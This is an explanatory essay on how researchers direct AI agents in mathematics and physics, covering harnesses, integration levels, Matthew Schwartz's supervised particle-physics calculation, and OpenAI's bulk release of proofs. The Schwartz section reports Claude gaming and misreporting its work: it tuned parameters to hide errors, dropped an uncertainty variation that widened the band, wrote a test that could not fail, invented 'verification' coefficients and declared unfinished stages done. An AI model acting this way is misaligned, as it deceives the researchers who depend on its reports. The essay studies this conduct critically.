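# Directing AI systems in research: what the human contributes, how it is checked, and who gets the credit

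## What it means to direct an AI system in research

Directing an AI system in research means doing the human part of a project in which the system does much of the work. The person who directs chooses the problem, builds the software and instructions around the system, steers it while it works, checks what it produces and explains the result. The practice is recent. *The Agentic Researcher* (Zimmer, Pelleriti and colleagues, 2026) describes how researchers at the Zuse Institute Berlin left a system alone for more than twenty hours while it ran over forty machine-learning experiments. The system produced a written report of promising improvements, but the researchers still had to find out whether any of them were new.

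Mathematics and computing have moved fastest. *AutoResearch AI* (2026), a survey of the field, gives a plausible reason: a computer can store, rerun and easily check a proof or a program, whereas laboratory biology and medicine depend on slow physical experiments.

### The basic terms

The *model* at the centre of such a system is a large language model, a program that takes in text and predicts what comes next. It processes text as *tokens*, which are words or pieces of words. *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (Liu, 2026) gives "apple" as an example of one token and splits "unbelievable" into three. To write anything, including a proof, the model assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary, and the software draws one, adds it to the text and repeats the calculation.

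Before the final answer, many models write a *reasoning trace*, the text in which they work towards it. The name makes it sound exotic, but as the programmer Armin Ronacher pointed out, a trace is ordinary text in a scratchpad. Companies usually hide it from users. Models that anyone can download do show their traces, which can be long and confusing. A *transcript* is wider: Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, a guide from the company that makes the Claude models, defines it as the complete record of an attempt, with every output, tool call and intermediate result. (Anthropic also uses "trace" for this complete record, which causes some confusion.)

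On its own, a model only produces text. It becomes an *agent* when other software runs it in a loop. The model writes a request, such as for a literature search or a short calculation. The software carries out the request and adds the result to the model's input, and the model then chooses its next step. That software, together with its files, instructions and checks, is the *harness*. Liu writes this as agent = model + harness. A *subagent* is an agent that another agent starts for part of a task. In the setup that Anthropic's *How the two-thirds argument was found* describes, a subagent receives only a written brief and the files it names, not the conversation behind them. A *run* is one continuous stretch of work by an agent or a team of agents, and may last minutes or days.

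Whether a run succeeds can depend on the harness. Liu compared models in their ordinary web interface, at the strongest setting, with the same generation of models inside Rethlas, an open-source harness in which one agent writes a proof and another, starting afresh each time, referees it. On a question about algebraic groups, GPT-5.5 Pro gave a wrong proof in the web interface, while GPT-5.5 inside Rethlas produced a correct one in 44 minutes, given only the problem statement. On a conjecture in number theory, GPT-6 Astra needed many rounds of human guidance in the web interface but none inside Rethlas with a stricter checking program attached.

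Liu helped build Rethlas and chose the examples, so they show what a harness can do but not how often it does so. The number theory case is still useful for judging how much people contributed to a project. Someone watching that run would have seen no guidance, because the builders had already written mathematicians' working habits into the software.

*Lean* is a programming language in which a computer checks that each step of a mathematical proof follows from the stated definitions and assumptions. Writing a statement and its proof in such a language is called *formalization*. People still have to check that the formalized theorem is the one they meant, a point Yates (2026) made for general readers in *AI may have helped solve the most famous problem in maths*.

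### Prompting and directing

*Passive prompting* means giving a model a task and accepting the output, with no later intervention that depends on its content. A useful test is whether the person could have written their follow-up messages before seeing the output. Someone who types "keep going" fifty times could have, so they prompted passively despite sending many messages.

*MathCoPilot* (2026) presents a system for mathematicians and AI models to work together. According to the paper, the question-and-answer format of a chat window prevents a mathematician from adding an insight or changing the model's direction while it is generating. Zimmer and colleagues use agents that run from a computer's command line, where the researcher can stop the work at any point, inspect it and restart it with revised instructions.

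Directing consists of five tasks. *Choosing* means deciding which question is worth a run and stating it precisely enough to recognize an answer. *Building* means setting up the harness, which determines the agent's tools, the files it sees, and the rules it follows. *Steering* means changing what the system works on, or how, during a run. *Checking*, or verification, means determining whether an output is correct and whether it answers the researcher's question. *Explaining* means turning the output into something other people can follow and use. The tasks overlap in time, and a single step can belong to more than one. For example, writing a rule that makes an agent test its own formulas is part of both building and checking. A passive prompter does a little of the choosing and perhaps none of the other tasks.

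Liu divides mathematical research into six stages: discovery, problem solving, verification, understanding, communication and application. The agents in Liu's notes cover problem solving and verification. Directing includes part of the work in those two stages and much of the work before and after them, where software has done less.

Researchers who have divided work with an AI system tend to keep the same tasks for themselves. *The AI Research Assistant* (2026) recommends keeping research direction, problem formulation and final assessment under human control, and testing the model's output on numerical examples, special cases and limiting behaviour. *Agentic Neurosymbolic Collaboration for Mathematical Discovery* (2026) is a case study in combinatorial design, the branch of mathematics that arranges objects into balanced patterns. In the researchers' own judgement, they would probably have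 missed the numerical pattern on which their result rests without the agent, because it emerged only from calculations across many sizes of the problem. They also judge that the work would have stayed in an algebraic dead end if they had not intervened, since the agent never proposed the change of approach that led out of it. Unlike most accounts, the study identifies a specific moment when a person changed the course of the work, though it covers only one project from early 2026, and stronger models have come out since.

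### The same lemma twice

An invented example makes the difference easier to see. A researcher has a list of *n* numbers that add up to zero. On the way to a larger theorem she needs a lemma, a small auxiliary result. Take every pair of numbers on the list, square their difference, and add up all these squares. The total is always some multiple of the sum of the squares of the numbers themselves. What is the multiple? (Current models would not stumble over anything this small. It is small so that a reader can check it.)

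Suppose she types the question into a chat window as a single prompt. The system returns a tidy proof that the multiple is 2*n*, and she copies it into her paper.

Now suppose she gives the question to an agent, with a plan: expand the square of the difference, sum over all pairs, and only then use the fact that the numbers sum to zero. She also supplies a test case. For the numbers 1, 2 and −3, the squared differences are 1, 16 and 25, which sum to 42. The squares of the numbers are 1, 4 and 9, which sum to 14. So for three numbers the multiple has to be 3.

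Halfway through, she reads the agent's notes and finds that it has abandoned the plan and is trying to derive the claim for *n* numbers from the claim for *n* − 1 numbers. She tells it that this cannot work as it stands, because the remaining numbers will generally no longer add up to zero once one is removed. The agent returns to the expansion and gets 2*n*. For three numbers that is 6, which fails the test case. The agent's sum had counted each pair twice, once in each order. Counting each pair once gives *n*, which passes the test case.

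The proof of 2*n* contained no false step, but it was about ordered pairs, which she had not asked about. Lean would have accepted it if someone had formalized it in that form. She contributed a three-step plan and a test with three numbers before the run, and only one remark during it. She still has to explain the result. In the paper she might add that the zero-sum condition removes exactly one term from the calculation, so that a reader with a different list knows what to put back.

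Zimmer and colleagues describe an agent that derives a formula with a factor of two missing. The results look plausible, and the agent would keep building on them if a script did not check the formula against a brute-force count on small cases. Their agents' instructions therefore include a standing rule to assume that a claim is wrong until something has verified it. In one of their projects, on an optimization method, the agent's checks caught a reversed inequality in its own derivation before any experiment relied on it. No person stepped in at that point, so the human contribution was the rule, which someone had written before the project began.

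### Five levels of integration

The amount of work researchers hand over to AI systems varies widely. Zimmer and colleagues divide this range into five levels, each named for the AI system's role.

| Level | Name | What the AI system does | What the researcher does |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Classical | Nothing; the researcher uses ordinary mathematical software and programming languages | Everything |
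| 1 | Consultant | Answers single questions in a chat window, on concepts, literature or possible approaches | Asks the questions and evaluates the answers |
| 2 | Typist | Writes code and text in an editor but does not run any of it | Thinks, reviews, and accepts, edits or rejects each piece |
| 3 | Collaborator | Carries out one described task at a time, running and correcting its own code | Reviews each output and assigns the next task |
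| 4 | Research Associate | Follows a research plan through many experiments, for hours or days | Sets the direction, steers and audits |

A system moves from Typist to Collaborator when it starts to run what it writes and react to the outcome. It becomes a Research Associate when it no longer stops after every task but decides what to do next and moves on to the next experiment without waiting.

Before a Level 4 run starts, Zimmer and colleagues give the agent a research question with criteria for success, the tools and data to investigate it, and any prior work, including approaches that have already failed. The agent asks clarifying questions and drafts a plan, which the researcher approves or refines. During the run, the researcher reads the agent's report from time to time and adjusts priorities. Zimmer and colleagues consider this a normal part of Level 4, not a return to Level 3. They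 acknowledge that an agent can still spend too long on an unproductive path, and that neither its literature search nor its own checks can replace a rigorous human review.

A single project usually involves several levels. A mathematician might leave an agent running numerical experiments overnight at Level 4, ask a chatbot to explain an unfamiliar theorem at Level 1, and work out the central argument on paper. A Level 4 agent can also pass subtasks to components with less freedom. A level therefore describes a task better than it describes a paper or a person.

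The level also doesn't measure how well a researcher directed the work. A researcher at Level 4 can hand over a plan and submit whatever comes out without ever looking at the report, which is passive prompting on a large scale, while someone working at Level 1 can dispute every line the AI writes.

Zimmer's level numbers are also easy to confuse with those of another scale. *AutoResearch AI*, a survey from May 2026, uses levels L0 to L4, based on who controls the work, who executes it and who has the authority to validate it. Its L4 is research from start to finish in which routine progress no longer needs people. The survey treats this as an upper bound that no system had reached, whereas Zimmer's Level 4 was already existing practice two months earlier. Zimmer's Level 4 would be at about L2 on the survey's scale, "Human-Verified, AI-Executed", because a researcher still has to decide whether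 the results hold.

### Why the question became pressing in 2026

At the start of 2026, the exact size of the human share mattered little. Liu reports that in January models were solving minor problems from the collection left by the mathematician Paul Erdős, most of them within easy reach of known methods and some already solved in the literature. In May, an OpenAI model disproved Erdős's conjecture on unit distances, a well-known question about points in the plane. In July, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, used Claude to find a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture in three dimensions. In November, Alpöge and Claude proved the Riemann hypothesis, which had been open since 1859.

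Accounts of what people did in such projects differ widely. Anthropic reported that a staff member with no mathematical training mostly sent variants of "keep going" during a run that improved a long-standing bound on the zeros of the Riemann zeta function. When Claude agents formalized Fermat's Last Theorem over eleven days, people commented on priorities or offered encouragement, and according to Anthropic they wrote no mathematics beyond the one-line statement of the goal. OpenAI released 722 manuscripts with no human authors in October. *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes a letter in which Alpöge, an expert, describes guiding Claude to the right setting for the proof before "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line".

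Most of these accounts come from the companies that sell the models or from people who work there, and a story of research done with very little human input is good advertising for them. The accounts also differ in what they count as human input. A tally of messages sent during a run includes some of the steering but none of the other four tasks. In the Fermat project, for example, a team built a new harness before the run began, and after the run on zeta zeros, two mathematicians went through the paper to establish what it proved.

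## One physics calculation supervised from start to finish

In the last two weeks of December 2025, Matthew Schwartz, a Harvard physics professor, had Claude Opus 4.5 do a particle physics calculation and write the paper. He gave instructions and read the results, but never edited a file himself. He described the work in March 2026 in a guest post on Anthropic's science blog. The blog isn't a neutral source, since Anthropic makes Claude, but much of the post is about what Claude got wrong and how he noticed.

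### The problem and why he chose it

When an electron and a positron collide at high energy, they can produce a spray of other particles. The *C-parameter* is a number between 0 and 1 that describes the shape of the spray. It is 0 when the particles fly off in opposite directions along one line, and 1 when they spread evenly in all directions. Experimenters have measured very precisely how often each value occurs. Quantum chromodynamics, the theory of the strong nuclear force, should predict those measurements, but its equations are too hard to solve exactly, so physicists calculate a series of ever smaller corrections and stop after a few terms.

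Near *C* = 3/4 the corrections stop getting smaller. The paper that came out of the project, Schwartz (2026), *Resummation of the C-Parameter Sudakov Shoulder Using Effective Field Theory*, explains why. The first term in the series describes collisions that produce three particles. Their highest possible *C* is exactly 3/4, reached when they share the energy equally and fly apart at 120 degrees. A higher *C* requires a fourth particle, so the first term has a definite height just below 3/4 and drops to zero above it. The second term contains the square of the logarithm of *C* − 3/4, which grows without limit as *C* approaches 3/4 from above. At *C* = 0.751 that square is already about 48. The predicted curve therefore has a spike with no physical meaning at this point, which physicists call a *Sudakov shoulder*.

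The standard fix is *resummation*, which means finding the troublesome logarithms in every term of the series, including the terms nobody has calculated in full, and adding them all up to get a smooth total. This requires a *factorization formula*, which splits the prediction into pieces that a physicist can calculate separately. Here there is one piece for the initial collision, one for each of the three jets of particles, and one for the low-energy ("soft") radiation around them. An error in this formula makes every later step of the calculation wrong.

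Schwartz was confident that he could have done all this himself. Catani and Webber had worked out the largest logarithms in 1997, and he and two colleagues had recently developed the method he needed for two similar quantities. He compares the job to the projects his department gives second-year graduate students. These follow up on earlier work, with established methods and a clear endpoint, and the supervisor can quickly see when something has gone wrong. He reasoned that if an AI system couldn't manage a project whose every step he could check, it certainly couldn't manage one that called for creativity and good judgement.

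He first asked all the leading models of the time for the whole paper in a single prompt, and they all failed.

### Rules, plan and first draft

He then set himself strict rules. He would work only through text prompts to Claude Code, Anthropic's agent for writing and running code, and would not edit files or paste in his own calculations. He could paste in calculations by OpenAI's GPT or Google's Gemini, provided he had obtained those through text prompts too. He wanted to find out whether the kind of instructions one might give a talented student were enough to produce a good physics paper.

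Schwartz had Claude, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3.0 each draft a plan, then merge the best ideas. Claude broke the merged outline into 102 tasks in seven stages, from the geometry of the collision to the final write-up. It did the tasks in order, saving each result in a separate text file and writing a summary file for every stage. Before starting a new task, it read its earlier summaries. Schwartz found these files very helpful, because models do better when they can look material up than when they have to keep it in a long conversation.

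The first pass through the stages took about two and a half hours, and Claude already needed supervision. It said Stage 1 was finished after doing seven of the fourteen tasks. In Stage 2 it crashed and lost its place, and he told it to do one task at a time and wait for him to look. Later it tried to merge two tasks into one.

For the numerical work, Claude got an old simulation program called EVENT2 running and, after some trouble with factors of two, produced a plot in which theory and simulation agreed very well. Its first attempt at prose read like notes. It also kept leaving out its own results, so before each new section he had it go back through the task files one by one. By the end of the third day, Claude had completed 65 tasks and written a 20-page draft with equations, plots and references. The draft looked professional, but he found problems when he read it closely.

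### What he found on reading it

When Schwartz asked Claude to confirm that the draft contained all its results, Claude reported that a formula in the paper was incorrect. When he questioned a term containing the logarithm of 3, Claude answered, "I was just masking the problem." He looked further and found that Claude had been adjusting parameters until the plots matched, instead of looking for the mistakes that caused the mismatch.

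After a couple more days of fixes, Claude found no more errors when he asked it to look. It also made an excellent-looking plot with an *uncertainty band*, the shaded region that shows how far off a prediction might be. Physicists draw such a band by varying certain energy scales in the calculation. A complete answer would not depend on these scales, so the spread gives a rough idea of how much the missing terms matter. He had asked for three kinds of variation, but Claude had dropped one because it made the band too wide, and had then adjusted the curve because it wasn't smooth enough. For the finished paper, Claude recalculated the curve for up to 495 combinations of settings and used the highest and lowest values as the edges of the band, which gave an uncertainty of 15 to 20 percent either way near the shoulder.

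The worst error was in the factorization formula, near the beginning of the paper. The formula looked natural, and even Schwartz didn't spot the error right away. Claude had carried over a piece from a different physical system without adapting it. The C-parameter near the shoulder needs its own *jet function*, the piece of the formula that describes a single jet, because only momentum at right angles to the plane of the three jets can push *C* above 3/4. Schwartz needed hours to be sure this was the problem. He then needed only one prompt to get it fixed. He told Claude that its treatment of the jets was wrong and that it had to "derive and calculate a new jet function from first principles". Claude did so and recalculated what depended on it.

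Other mistakes were smaller but kept coming:

- He asked for proof that the formulas agreed with the ordinary series when expanded. Claude wrote "verification" documents containing coefficients that appeared nowhere in the paper.
- The draft asserted, with no derivation, that soft radiation raises *C* in simple proportion to its energy. When Claude started again from scratch, it found that the effect depends on the square of the momentum out of the plane. GPT then solved the integral that followed. (The paper's statement of contributions nevertheless credits Claude with all the calculations.)
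- A test of the computer code turned out to be one that the code could not fail. Claude had replaced the real formula with a simplified product that gave the expected answer automatically.
- Claude kept drifting back to textbook conventions after he had told it to use others, and it left abandoned sections in the draft.

It took about a week to get the results right. He had GPT and Gemini check Claude's detailed calculations before checking them himself. Agreement among all three was a good sign but not proof, because in a few places all three had missed the same terms.

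At least one error survived all this. Early in the version dated 7 January 2026, Schwartz's paper gives a formula for *C* as a sum over pairs of particles. For three equal particles at 120 degrees, the formula gives 3/8, but the correct value is 3/4, which the paper derives a page later. The factor in front of the sum would be right if the sum counted every pair twice, but it counts each pair once. The lemma above had a similar mix-up. The calculation continues with a separate formula for three particles, which is correct.

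### What took expertise and what took persistence

An appendix to Anthropic's published post, *vibe physics*, lists 270 sessions, 51,248 messages, 110 drafts and about 40 hours of computing for the simulations. Claude read about 27.5 million tokens and wrote about 8.6 million. Schwartz puts his own supervision at 50 to 60 hours. The number of messages is a poor measure of his share of the work, because most of them must have passed between Claude and its tools. Otherwise he would have handled about one every four seconds.

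He estimates that the project would have taken him three to five months without AI, or one to two years with a second-year student, and concludes that Claude made him ten times faster. Nobody did the calculation without AI for comparison. By his figures, finishing in two weeks instead of three to five months is roughly six to eleven times faster.

The table below sorts his main interventions by whether someone with no training in physics could have made them.

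| What Claude had done | What Schwartz did | What it took |
|---|---|---|
| Declared a stage finished with half its tasks undone | Counted the tasks | Persistence |
| Left its own results out of the draft | Had it go through the task files before each section | Persistence |
| Found one error and stopped looking | Repeated "Check again" until it found nothing new | Persistence |
| Made plots with badly placed labels | Had it move them, one by one | Persistence |
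| Invented coefficients in a "verification" | Compared the document with the paper | Mostly persistence |
| Left out part of the uncertainty band | Recognized that the band looked too good | Mostly expertise |
| Covered up a problem with a logarithm of 3 | Noticed that the term looked wrong | Expertise |
| Did not know which checks to run | Named the standard ones in the field | Expertise |
| Used a jet function from another system | Traced the fault to the jets | Expertise |
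| Missed terms that GPT and Gemini also missed | Went through the calculation himself | Expertise |

A patient person who knew no physics could have made the interventions in the first four rows, and could have written "Check again" before seeing any output. By the test in the previous section, that is still passive prompting. For the expert interventions, Schwartz found that he only had to name a standard check, however briefly or rudely, and Claude would carry it out in about five minutes. He estimates that a student who didn't know how to do these checks might need two weeks for each. Every one of these checks exposed mistakes in the equations or the code.

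Repeatedly asking Claude to check its work also had a limit. The factorization formula was still wrong when Claude stopped finding errors, and asking again would not have changed that. If he pushed Claude to think deeply about something for long enough, it eventually gave him the answer he seemed to want, whether or not it was justified.

### Was the supervision the physics?

A week after the post appeared, an astrophysicist replied in Ergosphere's *The machines are fine. I'm worried about us* (2026). According to the essay, the project's real lesson was that "the supervision is the physics". Schwartz caught the errors because he had spent decades doing such calculations by hand and knew what the answer should look like. If a beginner had supervised the same project, it argues, the paper would have been wrong, and neither the beginner nor Claude would have caught the errors.

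The factorization formula supports this. Working alone, Claude produced a polished paper with a false central result, and an expert needed several hours to find out why. But the slogan goes too far, because Schwartz didn't calculate the new jet function or solve the hardest integral. Those are physics too, and they account for much of the time he saved. Duraisamy gives a more accurate description in *The final few feet*, writing that Claude got most of the way to the result and that the rest took Claude plus hours of expert verification. Duraisamy limits this claim to the present and to this problem.

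The two differ on how long it will hold. Ergosphere argues that stronger models will only widen the range of problems a supervised system can tackle, and that the supervisor will still have to know what the answer should look like. This is its reply to people who say that better models will soon stop making such mistakes. The essay made this prediction in March 2026, about models that others have since overtaken.

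The best evidence on this so far comes from *TheoPhysEval* (Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues, October 2026), which collected 50 unpublished problems from specialists across theoretical physics. A world expert in the right specialty could typically solve one in a day or less. Many contributors took a calculation from one of their recent papers and changed it enough that nobody could guess the new answer from the old one. Each agent got the problem without hints, could search the web and run code, and normally had up to eight hours. GPT-6 Astra solved 49 of the 50, at an average cost of less than $3. Claude Opus 5.5 solved 46, Gemini 3.8 Flash solved 34, and two models that anyone can download solved 27 and 21.

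One of the problems concerns a type of black hole in four dimensions. The closest published paper covers the five-dimensional case, so its formulas have to be adapted, which requires much the same care that Claude had failed to take in December. Gemini and one of the downloadable models used the five-dimensional formulas unchanged, while Astra and Opus 5.5 adapted them correctly.

Kagan-Kans (2026), in *I spoke to seven physics experts grappling with the AI revolution*, reports that Astra scored nearly 90 percent when first graded. The organizers showed it the human solutions to the problems it had missed and asked where it had gone wrong. Its response attributed the mistakes to the humans. The experts rechecked their work, and Chandra and colleagues found that Astra had been right in every case where an expert corrected a solution. Its one remaining failure was on a problem that partly depended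 on a play on words. Andreas Karch, a physicist at the University of Texas at Austin who had supplied one of the faulty solutions, now runs his old papers through Astra, one a day, and gets comments on nearly all of them.

On calculations that take about a day, the answer the experts thought was right was sometimes worse than the model's. A supervisor who had insisted on the experts' answer would have introduced an error, which complicates the argument in Ergosphere.

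Schwartz's project was much longer, though. Three to five months is roughly 60 to 100 working days. Suppose a model got each day's work right 98 percent of the time and nobody checked it. If the errors were independent, the chance of finishing without one would be between 13 and 30 percent. This estimate is crude, since a good agent checks its own work and some days' work is harder than others. Still, a model with a near-perfect score on short problems could produce a long paper that contains a mistake.

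Chandra and colleagues also graded only the final answers, so an agent could have reached the right number by a bad argument. Because matching numbers don't show that an argument is valid, *PHYRD* (2026), another physics benchmark, contains 63 problems on deriving published results and 43 on working out what happens when the theoretical assumptions change. Schwartz had seen this problem when theory and simulation matched in a draft whose central formula was wrong.

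The larger omission is the choice of problem, which comes before the calculation. If a problem proves too hard, a good researcher looks for a simpler one that is just as interesting. In the experience of Chandra and colleagues, current agents are not good at changing direction like this. When asked for new problems, the agents focused on details that a person might find uninteresting. The researchers say they can't quantify these impressions and that others may have had different experiences.

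They also remarked that autonomous agents had not yet made a notable breakthrough in theoretical physics. A month later, Anthropic announced results from Claude Fable 5.2 in *Claude solves two open problems in the physics of black holes* (2026). Before that, a physicist turned science writer had publicly challenged AI companies to complete a calculation that researchers knew how to do in principle, but that was hard because of its size. Claude finished it within about a month, as he recounts in *Yes, Claude can do Nine Loops* (von Hippel, 2026). The problems in both cases had already been identified.

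At a physics conference in March, Matthew Ginsberg of Google DeepMind told Schwartz that asking good questions was still entirely a human job, but both men thought AI systems might learn to do it within a decade, Chua (2026) reports in *Is 'vibe physics' the future?*. Schwartz has since stopped "fighting Claude" and let it look for problems that suit it, as he describes in *Claude-shaped science* (Schwartz, 2026). Claude found links between his kind of exact calculation and a dozen or so other fields, including ecology and population genetics. At first, many of the links were technically correct but of little scientific interest, so he brought in experts from those fields to steer the work towards questions they cared about.

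## Choosing the problem and writing the brief

Schwartz chose a calculation he could have done himself, so that he could check every step. Most researchers would rather have a result they can't get themselves, which means they can't check the work as thoroughly. Before a run starts, they decide which problem to hand over and write the *brief*, the instructions and background material the agent starts from.

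### Criteria for a suitable problem

The ideal problem is worth solving and has a clear endpoint, an answer that is easy to check, and enough literature for the system to build on. Few problems meet all four criteria, because the criteria conflict with one another.

Some results are much easier to check than others. In 1769, Leonhard Euler conjectured that a fifth power can never be the sum of fewer than five fifth powers. Two centuries later, a computer search found that 27⁵ + 84⁵ + 110⁵ + 133⁵ = 144⁵. Anyone with a calculator can confirm in a few minutes that both sides equal 61,917,364,224, without knowing how the search worked. A new theory can't be checked this way, because it consists of definitions and a way of looking at a subject. Other mathematicians find out whether it is any good by using it, which can take decades. The theory may still be worth far more than the counterexample,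 which refuted Euler's conjecture but explained almost nothing.

Even counterexamples are not always easy to check. In *A Discovery by Accident?*, vzocca writes that the model that disproved Erdős's unit distance conjecture in May produced an infinite family of arrangements of points. Nobody can check an infinite family one arrangement at a time, so mathematicians had to verify a proof that covered all of them.

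A problem with a clear endpoint can also be hard to check. Each of the ten research-level problems in First Proof states exactly what to prove, but the proofs are complete arguments in specialized fields, and OpenAI's *Our First Proof submissions* (2026) acknowledges that their correctness is hard to establish without expert review. The research organization Epoch AI avoided this difficulty in its benchmark of unsolved problems. According to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath*, the benchmark includes only problems that professional mathematicians have tried and failed to solve, and for which a program can verify a proposed solution. Requiring verification by a program makes grading easy, but it presumably excludes most theory-building, however much mathematicians might want it.

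Existing literature gives a model methods to combine. When OpenAI released hundreds of results in October, the mathematician Roman Sauer found his favourite trick in the solutions to two of the problems. The trick, which he had used in a paper with a colleague, replaces a geometric space with an object from another field, ergodic theory. He wrote in Proofs and Prompts' *100+ reactions to 100+ solutions* (2026) that the two problems "could not be farther apart".

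But the more people have worked on a subject, the more likely it is that one of them has already answered the question. Mentat's *The redemption proof* (2026) describes OpenAI's announcement in October 2025 that a model had solved ten open Erdős problems. Within days Thomas Bloom, the mathematician who maintains the database of these problems, pointed out that the model had found solutions already in print. A label such as "open" means only that whoever keeps the list knows of no solution. Searching the literature before the run takes little effort compared with having to retract an announced discovery.

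No program can test whether a result is worth having. Epoch AI sorts its problems into tiers of significance by asking mathematicians, chiefly an editorial board, according to *About FrontierMath*. Bloom made a similar judgement in April 2026 when he listed his top ten Erdős problems. He published the list partly because recent AI announcements had led some people to think that all Erdős problems were trivial puzzles nobody had seriously tried. The unit distance problem was on his list, and five weeks later OpenAI announced that its model had settled it.

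### What a good brief contains

The material that Zimmer and colleagues give an agent before a Level 4 run makes a good checklist for a brief. A project in *The AI Research Assistant* provides an example of each item.

Tan Bui-Thanh, an engineer at the University of Texas at Austin, wanted to estimate the area under a curve from its height and first *n* − 1 derivatives at each end. The classical formula for the error requires the curve to have 2*n* derivatives, so it doesn't apply to less smooth curves. Bui-Thanh suspected that *n* derivatives would be enough. Two students worked on this for about ten weeks and proved it for *n* = 2 and *n* = 3, but the algebra became too messy for general *n*. Bui-Thanh then took the problem to AI models.

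He worked in chat windows and wrote no formal brief, so the brief in the table below is invented. It organizes his project under the headings that Zimmer and colleagues use.

| Part of the brief | What it might contain here | What can happen without it |
|---|---|---|
| Question | For every *n*, find an explicit formula for the error that needs only *n* derivatives | The agent offers a numerical procedure instead, as the students had |
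| Tools and data | A computer algebra program | The agent does long algebra in prose and drops a factor |
| Prior work | A published proof of the simplest case; the students' formulas for *n* = 2 and *n* = 3 | The agent spends its time deriving them again |
| Failed attempts | The students' equations for general *n*, and the point where they gave up | The agent gets stuck in the same place |
| Judging success | The formula must reproduce the students' two cases and come with a proof | The agent returns a plausible formula that nobody can quickly test |

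One model gave Bui-Thanh a formula with missing factorials after reporting a thorough verification. He asked another model the same question and got the correct formula.

It is more useful for a brief to record where a failed attempt stopped and why than to forbid the approach. One of the models had seen the students' work and followed a similar strategy, but dropped some of their equations that it found to be redundant. It then solved *n* = 4 and *n* = 5 almost at once. An instruction to avoid the students' method would have ruled this out.

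Zimmer and colleagues recommend giving the agent as much detail as possible. They found it especially useful to supply working code, if there is any, and a written account of the problem and the approaches already tried. Their agent asks clarifying questions, then writes the final instructions into a file that it reads at the start of every session. Answering the questions takes the researcher a few minutes, while a plan with too little detail can waste a night of computing.

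### When the brief asks for the wrong thing

A badly worded brief can lead an AI system to give a correct answer to an easier question than the one intended, which is harder to notice than a wrong answer.

Suppose a number theorist wants a new way of writing 3 as the sum of three cubes, with negative numbers allowed. She asks an agent for three whole numbers whose cubes add up to 3. The agent answers 1, 1 and 1, which is correct, and a program that adds up the cubes will accept it. She rules out this solution and gets 4, 4 and −5, since 64 + 64 − 125 = 3. Mathematicians have long known that one too. A third solution exists, but its two largest numbers have 21 digits each. To get what she wants, she has to list both of these known solutions in the brief and add that reordering the same numbers doesn't count. The brief needs this prior work because the question has an easy answer without it.

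She sees the problem immediately with three small numbers. In a 60-page proof, the easier reading may depend on one condition in a definition, and she may not notice this until she tries to use the theorem for something else. A Lean proof has the same weakness unless someone compares the formal statement with the intended one.

Requests to check something can go wrong in the same way. Bui-Thanh asked a model to verify one of his students' proofs and got the reply, "The proof is rigorous and correct! Nice work." This made him suspicious, and he asked the model to follow the derivation and check the algebra in each step. It produced a detailed check that greatly sped up his own review. The first reply may well have been right, but it gave only a verdict, and he needed something he could examine.

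### OpenAI's release of 6 October 2026

OpenAI chose problems very differently in the autumn of 2026. It began training a new internal model on 28 August. By 21 September, according to OpenAI's *Advisory Group on Mathematics and Artificial Intelligence*, the model had solved the Navier–Stokes problem, which carries a million-dollar prize, and more than 100 other long-standing open problems. On 6 October, the company published 722 manuscripts with solutions to, or progress on, 372 problems.

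TechSpot's *OpenAI publishes 722 AI-generated math papers as researchers challenge its closed model* (2026) reports that OpenAI's model received about 4,000 problems. Most of the results came from a single prompt to a single agent, according to Dent's *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems* (2026). OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* puts the average computing effort per result at about three hours of ChatGPT Pro, the company's premium service.

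Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026), in *On mass-produced math*, report that OpenAI counts 63 percent of the release's 372 problems as fully solved, and that the model solved special cases of another 27 percent. That makes roughly 234 full solutions, or about 6 percent of the problems attempted. Only 78 of the results are counterexamples, so the model was not just refuting conjectures with single examples. Complete Lean proofs accompanied 42 percent of the results.

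OpenAI said that its standard single-prompt procedure did not produce the most celebrated result, a 199-page proof that the Riemann zeta function has no zeros with real part above 7/8. (Under the Riemann hypothesis, all the nontrivial zeros have real part exactly 1/2.) Leech and colleagues infer from this that the proof needed far more than three hours of computing.

On 7 October, OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts. A sign error had invalidated an argument in one of them, and with it a construction that the other two relied on, according to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026). The company also revised fourteen others. It repaired proofs, clarified assumptions, fixed an outdated citation and corrected statements, as reported in *OpenAI因符号错误撤回三篇数学论文，陶哲轩转载“停止与OpenAI合作”倡议* (2026) from the Chinese financial news site 金融界. A corrected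 statement means that the manuscript had misdescribed what it proved, which is a different fault from a gap in the proof.

Three withdrawals out of 722 is few, and mathematicians often have to repair new proofs, but the error shows a risk of publishing in bulk. When manuscripts build on one another, a single wrong sign can invalidate several. The release also contains a 62-page solution to a version of Hilbert's tenth problem, on whether an algorithm can decide if an equation has a solution in fractions. It depends on two other new results from the same release.

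Someone with a week to spend on one problem has to guess in advance which one they can solve, while OpenAI could try thousands and keep what worked. The three-hour average covers only successful results, so it leaves out more than 3,600 attempts that produced nothing OpenAI published. If those attempts took as long as the successful ones, each success required about 32 hours of computing. That is still not much, but someone then has to decide whether the results are right and which of them matter, and much of that work falls to people outside the company. In August, OpenAI had released just ten results. OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* describes how people prepared those manuscripts with the model's help and how the model formalized every argument in Lean.

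The release doesn't show whether a careful brief still matters, because a single prompt can be long, and OpenAI published the prompts for only ten of the results. For the others, outsiders can't tell whether the model received one sentence or several pages of definitions and hints. They also can't tell whether different wording would have helped the model solve some of the problems it failed on. The day after the release, Marcus (2026), in *Complementary remarks from Gary Marcus and Terence Tao*, complained that the public knew neither the procedure nor the failure rate. He was too harsh about the failure rate, since OpenAI did give the number of problems attempted, but his complaint about the procedure was largely justified.

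### Who posed the questions

When an AI system works from a list of 4,000 open problems, people have already done much of the choosing. OpenAI still had to decide which problems to include, how to word them, how long to let the model work, and what to publish, and it may have automated some of those decisions. But other people had thought of the questions, usually years earlier, and their failed attempts had often shown that the obvious methods don't work. Olle Häggström, a Swedish mathematician, writes in *What I write about the day after the most earth-shattering event* (2026) that he found several problems in the release that he had tried to solve in the 1990s and early 2000s. They concern percolation, the study of how connections spread through a random network.

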